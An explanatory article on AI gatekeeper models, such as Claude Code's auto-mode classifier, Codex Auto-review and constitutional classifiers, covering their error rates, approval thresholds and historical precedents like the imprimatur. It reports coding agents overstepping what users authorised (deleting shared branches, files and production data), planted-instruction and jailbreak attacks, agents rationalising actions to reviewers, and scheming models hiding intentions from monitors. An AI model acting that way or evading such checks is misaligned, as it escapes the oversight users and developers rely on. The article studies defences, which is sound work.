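# Gatekeeper models that must approve other models' outputs, and how they fail

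## What a gatekeeper model is and how its errors are counted

A gatekeeper model is an AI system that must approve another AI system's output or action before it takes effect. The other system, called the proposer, might propose running a command, deleting a file or showing an answer, and the gatekeeper model approves or refuses. Such models came into wide use in 2026 with coding agents, which are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. These agents used to stop and wait for the user to click "approve". In Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode and OpenAI's Codex Auto-review, a second model decides whether to approve instead.

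Prior approval, a rule under which nothing takes effect until an approver has passed it, is much older than computers. A Catholic author once needed an imprimatur, a church authority's permission to print, and a drug company still needs a regulator's permission to sell. Such rules differ from punishment or correction afterwards. "Gatekeeper" on its own means any approver with this power, whether a model, a person or an institution. A system has a single-approver architecture if one gatekeeper's approval is enough and its refusal is final, or nearly so. How well such a system works depends heavily on how often that gatekeeper errs.

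### Three conditions

A model counts as a gatekeeper if it judges a proposal before the proposal has any effect, its refusal stops the proposal, and the rules set by whoever runs the system don't allow the proposer to go ahead without its approval. The model still counts as a gatekeeper if an agent breaks those rules by finding a back door.

People often use the same words for other systems, such as monitors, which only report. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests detectors that read the record of an agent's finished session and alert a human analyst if the agent seems to have obeyed instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or an email. The alert may come after the agent has already transferred money, for example. One product can contain both a monitor and a gatekeeper. Anthropic's *How we built Claude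 Code auto mode* describes a classifier that can refuse a command and a probe that scans what the agent reads and only attaches a warning if the text looks hostile.

A judge that only scores outputs also can't stop them from taking effect. Developers use its grades to update a model in training or to report benchmark results. The judge becomes a gatekeeper once somebody sets a cut-off and discards live outputs that score below it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue from their work at OpenAI that this change matters, because over-sensitivity is acceptable in a grader used for training but not in a reviewer that working programmers have to live with. Their own deployed reviewer is a critic, meaning that it only advises. It comments on proposed code changes but doesn't block them, and programmers change the code after 52.7% of its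 comments.

Gatekeeper models are hardest to distinguish from fixed rules. A sandbox, for instance, is a technical limit on which files and network addresses an agent can reach. It stops actions in advance, and the agent has no permitted way around it. But it can't judge individual actions, so a sandbox without network access blocks a request for a weather page as well as an upload of stolen passwords. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes its reviewer as trading determinism for expressivity. The reviewer can consider what the user asked for and what the action would do, but nobody can guarantee its answer. Counting a model's errors therefore requires running it on a large number of cases, whereas anyone can work out what a rule will refuse by reading it.

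### A reviewer one can ignore, a filter one can switch off

GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot code review. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and many projects require approvals before the change can join the main code. By default, Copilot's review does not count towards these approvals. Copilot is then a critic, because the programmer can ignore its review. Since September 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators can let its approval count, for a whole organisation or only for chosen file paths.

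Copilot does not quite meet the three conditions for being a gatekeeper. Its approval may now be enough, but if it withholds approval, the author can ask a human colleague to approve instead. It becomes a gatekeeper in the full sense only where the project's rules leave the author nobody else to ask. The same model can therefore be a gatekeeper in one setting and not in another, because this depends on the rules around it rather than on its name or skill.

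The other hard case is a filter that can be turned off. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers building on its Gemini models, lists adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and other categories. For recent models, these filters are off unless the developer turns them on. A separate layer of protections always blocks certain content, such as content that endangers children. An adjustable filter is only a tool for the developer, who can remove it, but it is a gatekeeper over the Gemini model, which is the proposer here. The model has no access to the settings, and its text has to get past the filter while the developer keeps it on.

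Gatekeepers differ in who can turn them off. A Claude Code user can leave auto mode with a keystroke, though Anthropic lets administrators block the mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Microsoft lets all its cloud customers adjust the thresholds of its content filters, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off.

### Miss rate and false-block rate

A gatekeeper can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that it approves. Its false-block rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable proposals that it refuses. Neither rate depends on how common harmful proposals are, so a user also needs that information to estimate how likely a refused proposal is to be harmful.

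In an invented example, a proposer produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful, and the gatekeeper has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. Of the 100 harmful outputs, the gatekeeper stops 90 and passes 10. It also blocks 999 of the 99,900 good outputs, so 999 of its 1,089 refusals, or about 92%, are mistakes.

The gatekeeper has still done something useful. Among the outputs it approved, about 1 in 9,900 is harmful, where the figure was 1 in 1,000 before. The flood of mistaken refusals comes from the rarity of harm, and it recedes as harm becomes common. With the same two error rates and the same 100,000 outputs:

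| Share of outputs that are harmful | Harmful outputs that get through | Harmful outputs the gatekeeper stops | Good outputs it blocks | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

If π is the share of proposals that are harmful, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of refusals that are correct is π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]. When π is small, this share depends mainly on f. If 1 in 1,000 proposals is harmful and the false-block rate is 1%, a gatekeeper that caught every harmful output would still be wrong in 91% of its refusals. To be wrong in only half of them, it would need a false-block rate of about 0.1%.

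The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. Abbasi and colleagues took a detector that, given one hijacked session and one clean one, ranks the hijacked one higher 88% of the time, a respectable score on the usual measure. They calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for spotting agents that go off course, has a test set in which 8.1% of cases are rogue. It reports that 60% of a language-model judge's alerts on that set are true, against 9% for a guard that matches fixed patterns. The judge has a 95.4% detection rate and a 5.6% false-positive rate, so if only 1 case in 1,000 were rogue, fewer than 2% of its alerts would be true. False positives are more disruptive in a gatekeeper than in a monitor, because a false refusal stops the work, while a false alert takes up some minutes of an analyst's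 time.

Published rates need reading with some care, because authors do not all divide by the same thing. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes "residual risk" in words as the probability that a model generates harmful content and the guardrail then accepts it, but its formula gives the probability of acceptance for content that is already harmful. In the invented example the verbal definition yields 0.01% and the formula 10%. (The same paper counts waiting time as a cost next to false refusals, which is sensible, and which neither error rate captures.)

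The choice of test cases affects a gatekeeper's measured error rates even more. Anthropic put auto mode's miss rate at 17% and its false-block rate at 0.4%. The 0.4% rests on 10,000 real actions, but the 17% rests on only 52, all real cases in which an agent had overstepped, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested auto mode on 128 tasks, written so that the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was vague, and found a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of those misses were actions the classifier never examined, because auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project without asking. On the 160 actions the classifier did examine, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-block rate was 31.9%. Ji and colleagues rightly do not present this as a contradiction of Anthropic's figure, since the workloads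 have little in common. Later in the year, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a miss rate of 7% against synthetic attacks and warned against taking it for the rate on real traffic.

A gatekeeper's measured error rate also depends on who decides what was harmful. When Trębacz and colleagues widened their set of planted-instruction attacks to include destructive deletions and data tampering, the share that their reviewer refused fell from 99.3% to 90.2%. Most of the extra misses were cases that the reviewer rated as not serious enough to refuse, and the researchers often agreed with the rating. The refusal rate alone can't show whether the gatekeeper or the labels were wrong in those cases.

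### When to approve

The two rates describe how a gatekeeper performs. They do not say how strict it should be, and for that one needs the costs. Let p be the probability that a particular proposal is harmful, H the cost of passing a harmful proposal and B the cost of blocking a good one. Approving costs pH on average. Refusing costs (1 − p)B on average. Approval is therefore the cheaper choice when

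pH < (1 − p)B,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p < B / (B + H).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the gatekeeper should approve anything less than 50% likely to be harmful. If passing a harmful output is 99 times as bad as blocking a good one, the threshold drops to 1%, and the gatekeeper should refuse a command that is 98% likely to be fine. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a general version of this standard result. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the penalty for a false positive divided by the sum of the penalties for both errors. Doctors can also use the formula in reverse, to infer from a patient's threshold how he weighs the two errors. A man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary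 biopsy (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008, *Extensions to decision curve analysis*).

By the same rule, the 1,089 refusals in the example can be justified even though 92% of them were wrong. Since 8.3% were correct, refusing the whole batch is better than approving it whenever B/(B + H) is below 8.3%, which means H is more than about 11 times B. That is easily true if a wrong approval deletes a production database and a wrong refusal only means retrying a command. It may well not be true for a chatbot that refuses harmless questions.

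H can vary between proposals. In Elkan's example, a bank must decide whether to approve card payments. It loses the whole sum if it approves a fraudulent payment, earns 2% if it approves an honest one, loses $20 of goodwill if it refuses an honest customer, and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudster. If B and H are the differences in payoff between the right and wrong decisions, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes 3.8%. Google's adjustable filters, by contrast, block content according to the probability that it is unsafe, regardless of its severity, so a developer who cares about severity must account for it manually in each category.

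All of this assumes that p is a real probability. Many classifiers produce scores that rank cases correctly but are not accurate probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) notes that the cost-based threshold is valid only for calibrated estimates. Scores can also be too high when harm is rarer in use than in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on examples of which half are harmful, and it gives some output a 90% probability of harm. Under Elkan's correction for a changed base rate, the same output has a probability of only 0.9% where 1 output in 1,000 is harmful. If H is 99 times B, the gatekeeper should refuse the output under the raw score but approve it under the corrected one. Such a mismatch is plausible, since attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases in eleven evaluations of agent monitors that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

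### Who bears the cost

H and B are the losses to everyone affected by a harmful approval and a mistaken refusal, respectively. A gatekeeper, or whoever tunes it, may be penalized for only a fraction h of H and a fraction b of B. The threshold that minimizes its expected penalty is then bB / (bB + hH). If H is again 99 times B, the right threshold is a 1% probability of harm. A gatekeeper penalized for all of H and a tenth of B will refuse anything above about 0.1%. If it is penalized for all of H and none of B, the threshold falls to zero, and it does best by refusing anything that carries any risk. If it is penalized for all of B and only a tenth of H, the threshold rises to about 9%. If it is penalized for all of B and none of H, it approves everything that is not certain to be harmful.

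The people who write a gatekeeper's instructions and choose its training examples respond to blame, and they are more likely to be blamed for a harmful approval than for a mistaken refusal. A harmful approval can leave a victim and an incident report, while after a mistaken refusal the agent may just try something else. Commercial pressure can push the other way. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that their code reviewer would find somewhat fewer bugs in return for fewer false alarms, reasoning that users bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. That tradeoff is reasonable for a critic, but a gatekeeper tuned the same way approves more of what it should stop.

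Changing a number can in principle correct a badly placed threshold, but four other failures are more fundamental. Capture is a lasting bias in the gatekeeper's decisions towards the interests of those it approves or of established producers. Delay is the loss that builds up while acceptable proposals wait for a decision. Ossification occurs when the approval standard stays fixed while the work under review changes. Circumvention means putting an output into effect without the gatekeeper's real scrutiny, whether legally or illegally.

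## How gatekeeper models work in coding agents and chat systems

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules handle routine actions, which make up most of what an agent does, and the gatekeeper model reviews the rest. Anthropic gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel version of a project's code, stored on the user's own machine or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

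### From the command to the verdict

Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order, and the first check that applies decides what happens. It starts with rules written by the user or an administrator, which can allow a command, refuse it or require human approval. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule permitting every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, stay in force. Claude Code then approves edits to files inside the project folder and actions that only read, such as listing the branches. The delete command is neither, so it goes to the classifier.

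Leaving project edits unreviewed keeps routine coding fast, and the user can inspect the edits later through version control, which records each change to the code. This is reasonable for ordinary source files but riskier for files that can take effect before anybody looks at them. Anthropic's current documentation page *Choose a permission mode* lists exceptions. Changes to the version-control system's own folder, to the scripts that run when a terminal opens and to Claude Code's settings go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them.

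The classifier is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026 and is now Sonnet 5 by default, regardless of which model the user has picked for the agent. It first answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully, and this second verdict counts. Since only the last instruction differs, the servers can reuse nearly all the computation from the first pass, and only the minority of actions flagged in that pass require reasoning.

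The classifier has to decide whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a narrower question than whether the action serves the user's goal. "Clean up old branches" does not mention the server, and the user may have meant only the branches on his own machine. Because the deletion is also irreversible, the classifier should refuse. Its instructions also require it to judge a command by what it would really do, so it must consider the content of any script the agent writes and then runs, and treat a chain of commands as one action.

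The block rules are written in plain prose, and Anthropic now sorts them into tiers. A hard denial holds whatever the user says, and by default it covers sending code or secrets to outsiders. A soft denial covers destructive acts such as a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history. Listed exceptions can lift a soft denial. The user can also lift one, but only by asking for the exact action, as in "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". Organisations can also describe their own servers and storage so that the classifier stops treating them as foreign. The classifier ignores any such description in the project's settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise contain permissive rules that would take effect.

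Some agents delegate tasks to other agents, called subagents. Inside the subagent, the first agent's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks authorised. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks each task when the agent hands it over, while the user's actual request is still visible, and can refuse it then. The classifier also reviews each of the subagent's actions, and its full record at the end. This final review only attaches a warning to the results, so at that stage the classifier acts as a monitor rather than a gatekeeper.

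### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code strips out the agent's explanations and all tool results, such as the text of files and web pages. Anthropic excluded the explanations because an agent can produce a persuasive rationalisation, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the step earlier, and a classifier that reads it may accept it. It excluded tool results because planted instructions enter through them, and a classifier that never reads them is not directly exposed to those instructions. The classifier seldom needs tool results anyway. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address, the command alone is enough to show that the user never asked for this.

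Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it read the agent's text and the tool results, it did worse on a test set of overeager actions, in which an agent honestly trying to finish a task goes beyond what the user authorised. When it read only the commands, without the user's messages, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

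Because of the cuts, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the agent may have looked it up or made it up. Under the current rules, the classifier blocks a forced delete of whatever folder a variable points to if the variable's value appeared only in earlier output. The command stays blocked until the agent writes out the path or the user names it, even if the folder was the right one.

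Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks what work is there and shows the classifier the result. It also checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private. These facts come from the application, so the agent's framing can't distort them. This seems the right fix, because a gatekeeper needs the facts about an action much more than it needs the proposer's account of it.

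Because of these cuts, the classifier complements a monitor that reads the agent's private reasoning. The classifier can still stop a harmful command if the agent conceals its intention in its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal a bad intention when the commands look innocent. The classifier will also block pushes if a user says "don't push anything until I've looked". But in a long session Claude Code condenses older parts of the conversation, and the classifier loses the instruction if the message containing it disappears. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

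### What the second stage gains and loses

Auto mode's two stages together have a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate. In March 2026, Anthropic also published rates for the first stage alone and for a third test set of synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. The real calls used in the tests came from Anthropic employees.

| | False-block rate, 10,000 real calls | Miss rate, 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
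|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

So if the 10,000 calls were all acceptable, the first stage alone would have blocked about 850 of them, and the second released all but about 40. It also released some actions that it should have held, roughly one in nine of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of cases, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs.)

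Whether the second stage is worth using depends on H, the loss from passing a harmful action, and B, the loss from blocking a good one. If a share π of calls is harmful, the second stage adds an expected loss of π × 0.104 × H per call from misses and saves (1 − π) × 0.081 × B from false blocks. With 1 harmful call in 1,000, it is worth using as long as H is less than about 780 times B, though this number is rough because the miss rates rest on so few cases. A deleted production database is a far greater loss than 780 retried commands, so for such actions the stricter first stage would be the better gatekeeper on its own.

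False blocks become more disruptive as they accumulate, however, because auto mode hands decisions back to the user after 20 blocks in a session. With only the first stage, which has a false-block rate of 8.5%, mistaken blocks alone would reach that limit after about 235 calls, and the user would have to approve actions manually again. At a rate of 0.4%, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 calls.

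In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger, such as a command that would overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request), or had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The same error may also explain why misses rise at the second stage, where the model has room to reason and can find a justification for the action. Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running agents with no checks, and "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully.

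### The August retest and the wider release

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code's Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. Before that, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. In the retest, the classifier missed 7% of all attacks, down from 12%. The results on attacks Anthropic had not seen are more informative, because a classifier can improve on attacks its developers have seen without improving in general. Among these unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

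Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers and looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which users approved actions by hand contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because another model graded the harm.

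On October 22, Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on the same three plans would default to auto mode starting the following week. Claude Code sessions on Enterprise plans still start in manual mode, though in August Anthropic had planned to switch them within about a month.

### Auto-review at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI's Codex relies mainly on a sandbox to limit what its agent can do. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files, edit permitted folders and run local commands without asking. It must request approval for anything else, such as a network connection, an edit elsewhere on the machine or a visit to a new website. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of to the user. *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits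 stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer judged the other 720, approving 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of 3. The ratios depend on how an organisation sets up the sandbox, and OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox rather than make the reviewer more lenient.

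A separate agent reviews actions because the main agent's purpose is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat a boundary as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the proposed action should run. OpenAI (2026) explains that, in its own use of Codex, the reviewer approves low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. Fixed rules there also allow some harmless commands outright, block connections to a public text-sharing site, and require approval for unfamiliar web addresses.

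Auto-review's reviewer reads much more than auto mode's classifier. It gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their results, and the request itself. Only the agent's hidden reasoning is withheld. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. It can often tell where a job number came from, but it also reads text that the agent or an outsider wrote. The published error rates don't show which design is better, because the two companies tested on different cases.

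Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. It scored 96.1% on a hard benchmark for monitors, but that benchmark counted a single refusal anywhere in a run as a success, which is easier than judging each action correctly. To measure false blocks, OpenAI tested Auto-review on real requests from March 2026 that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The false-block rate was 0.9% if all those users were right, but some of them probably clicked without reading, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The 0.9% also doesn't show that Auto-review is stricter than auto mode, whose rate is 0.4%, because OpenAI counted only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto-review's refusals were 0.07% of all actions.

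Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found cases in which the reviewer wrongly approved commands. They are fixing these, but do not expect this kind of system ever to give deterministic guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. Auto-review judges only what the agent asks to do outside the sandbox, at the moment it asks. A scheming model's request might look harmless, and the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues call for other methods to address that risk, such as monitoring the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of such monitoring inside the company, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigations and a human response.

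OpenAI has changed Auto-review several times since April. A Codex release of August 5 brought stricter defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026). *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by October OpenAI had made Auto-review mandatory for its own staff when they use Codex and had extended it to block attempts to disable monitoring.

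One test covers both products. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each, on the versions available in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic also published results with all checks off, in which the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This makes the test better evidence about the agents than about their gatekeepers. OpenAI had also released a newer Auto-review by the time the results came out.

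Reports from ordinary use are harder to interpret. In July, Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, quoted OpenAI's account of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files, most often when the sandbox and Auto-review were both off. We would expect this if the checks work, but we can't calculate how much they helped without knowing how many sessions ran in each mode.

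### Classifiers that stop an answer

In a chat system, the gatekeeper is a classifier that can block the model's answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, particularly those seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not instructions for making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic trained the classifiers on synthetic examples generated from these rules.

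The first generation of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also needed 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

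Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the January 2026 successor, which replaces the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This more than halved the number of successful jailbreaks by human testers but needed 50% more computing power. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the chat model already computes while writing. The probe screens every exchange, and only those it flags go on to the exchange classifier. The system then combines that classifier's judgement with the probe's.

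As in auto mode's two stages, the first check can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm only triggers a closer look. Meta does something similar with code, merging low-risk changes automatically after safety checks, a risk score and a review by a language model, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Unlike auto mode, which asks the same model the same question twice, the chat system uses two different instruments, a probe and an exchange classifier. Anthropic found that each catches things the other misses.

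The new system refused far fewer harmless queries and used far less computation. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, or 1 in 2,000, and Anthropic estimates that it added about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper, calculates that the finished system uses one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs without the lightweight first check.

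Its miss rate is less certain. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful questions). One discovery in 198,000 attempts is impressive, but it isn't a miss rate comparable to auto mode's 17%, because many of the attempts may have been hopeless or close copies of one another.

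This gatekeeper worked better with more context, while auto mode's worked better with less, probably because an answer can look harmless until one sees the question, whereas a command usually makes sense without the agent's commentary. The chat classifier also can't avoid the proposer's words, since they are what it judges.

### What happens after a refusal

A refusal by the chat classifier ends that answer, and the user can rephrase the question or give up. Anthropic describes only one escalation, from the check that uses less compute to the one that uses more, and no person takes part.

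Coding agents get another try after a refusal, because a gatekeeper that halted a six-hour job at the agent's first mistake would be of little use. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes a block as redirecting the agent to a different approach. The agent is notified of the refusal and instructed to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In March it also received the reason, but in most sessions it now gets only the words "Blocked by classifier". This gives the agent less to help it correct itself, but also less information about exactly what the classifier allows. Codex still returns the reviewer's reasoning. It tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome indirectly, and to stop and ask the user if no materially safer alternative exists. In OpenAI's own use, agents recovered without help after more than half of refusals.

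Both products limit how many times an agent can be refused before they interrupt it. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user then approves or refuses actions by hand. Approving the action on screen turns auto mode back on. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Because auto mode's limit of 20 is a running total, any long session will eventually reach it, even if every block was a mistake. Codex's limit of 10 in 50 is a refusal rate of 20%, about twenty times the usual rate, so reaching it is more likely to mean that something has gone wrong. The agent is often not at fault. Anthropic writes that repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

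Users can overrule some refusals. In auto mode, they can pick a blocked action from a list and let the agent retry it, but for a hard denial they must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A Codex user can approve one exact action for one retry. The reviewer reads that approval when it checks the retry, but it can still refuse if the policy forbids that kind of action, and the refusal stands at least until the user changes the mode.

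Sometimes the classifier gives no verdict, because its reply is unreadable or another safety check has refused its request. Auto mode then fails closed, meaning it treats the missing verdict as a refusal and does not run the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not mean the action is unsafe.

The hardest case is a session with nobody to ask, such as a scheduled overnight job. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such sessions when they reached the limit on blocked actions. Under the current rules, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This saves jobs that a few false blocks would otherwise end. However, the limit no longer stops an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions, and with no person watching, the classifier has to catch every one.

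## Earlier approval regimes and how far the comparison holds

Auto mode and Auto-review are less than a year old, so nobody yet knows how approvers of this kind change over time. Bishops, press licensers, medical boards and drug regulators have done comparable work for decades or centuries. Their record is useful here only if they worked like a language model in the relevant respects.

### The imprimatur and the Index

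When books were copied by hand, the Church mostly condemned works it considered dangerous after they appeared, since few copies existed and few people could read them. Printing put many more copies into circulation. *Censorship of Books* (Catholic Answers, 2019), a republished history by the Jesuit Joseph Hilgers, traces routine examination before printing to the University of Cologne, and Pope Sixtus IV praised the university for this practice in 1479. In 1487 Innocent VIII ordered the whole Church to adopt it, but almost everyone ignored the order.

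The rule that took hold is in the Fifth Lateran Council's *On printing books* (1515). In it, Pope Leo X forbade anyone to print anything until the bishop or his delegate, together with the local inquisitor, had examined it and signed a warrant. A printer who disobeyed would have his books burnt, pay a hundred ducats, stop printing for a year and be excommunicated. Leo also threatened to excommunicate examiners who charged for the warrant or delayed it. He was trying to make the gatekeeper bear part of B, the harm from holding up a good book. Few later regimes attempted this so directly.

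Today a Catholic book may need up to three approvals. A censor chosen by the bishop reads the manuscript and gives a written opinion. If he finds nothing against Church doctrine, he grants the *nihil obstat*, "nothing stands in the way". The bishop then decides whether to grant the imprimatur. An author who belongs to a religious order also needs permission from his superior, traditionally the *imprimi potest*, "it can be printed". The Council of Trent introduced this requirement for works on religious subjects in 1546. The superior must first consult at least one censor, though he can give general permission to a member who writes regularly for a periodical.

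Under the Holy See's *Code of Canon Law*, the censor may consider only official doctrine on faith and morals. His favourable opinion does not bind the bishop, who can still refuse but must then tell the author why. Approval covers only the original text, so a new edition or translation needs new approval. An imprimatur certifies that a book is free of doctrinal error, and a bishop can grant it to a book he thinks dull or mistaken on other matters. Auto mode's classifier has a similarly narrow task, since it checks only for authorisation.

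Leo's rule required approval for all books, but over the centuries authors stopped submitting anything except religious works, and Rome accepted this. Current law requires approval for editions of scripture, catechisms, prayer books and school textbooks on religious subjects. It only recommends approval for other works on theology or morals, although churches may not sell them without it.

For a lay author who needs approval, the bishop is nearly a single approver. His permission is enough, but his refusal is not quite final. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *On Some Aspects of the Use of the Instruments of Social Communication* (1992) gives the author a right to an answer and an appeal to Rome. The author can also try a second bishop, because the bishops of his home diocese and of the place of publication both have authority over the book. The author must disclose the first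 refusal, and the second bishop may not approve until he has learned the first one's reasons, which makes it harder for authors to seek out the more lenient bishop.

Unlike the imprimatur, the Index of Prohibited Books listed books already in circulation, and it bound readers and owners as well as printers. Rome issued the first list under that name in 1559, and a committee of cardinals maintained it from 1571. The committee generally waited for someone to report a book, and still fell behind. Hilgers, in the Catholic Answers article, concedes that Rome could not watch the presses of every country, and explains that the Church therefore also banned whole classes of books without naming titles. The Index was closer to a monitor with the power to punish than to a gatekeeper like the imprimatur. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Notification regarding the abolition of the Index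 of books* (June 1966) ended the list's legal force but still called it "morally binding", while the imprimatur remains in use.

### Press licensing in England

The English crown combined approval of texts with control over who could print. In 1557 Queen Mary chartered the Stationers' Company, the London guild of the book trade, and gave it a near-monopoly on printing. To publish a work, a member obtained a licence from the Company's wardens and entered it in a register. This licence mainly settled who owned the right to print the work. Churchmen, whom Elizabeth I put in charge of licensing in 1559, judged the content.

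In practice the churchmen saw few books. *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (Deazley, 2008) cites one historian's count of about 50 official licences among the register's 1,600 entries from 1557 to 1571. Another historian found church approval in 3% of entries in the 1560s, 7% in the 1570s and 42% in the 1580s. Printers seem to have thought that only religious, political and foreign texts needed approval. The crown relied more on treason laws and on proclamations against particular books. England under Elizabeth is therefore weaker evidence about prior approval than its laws suggest.

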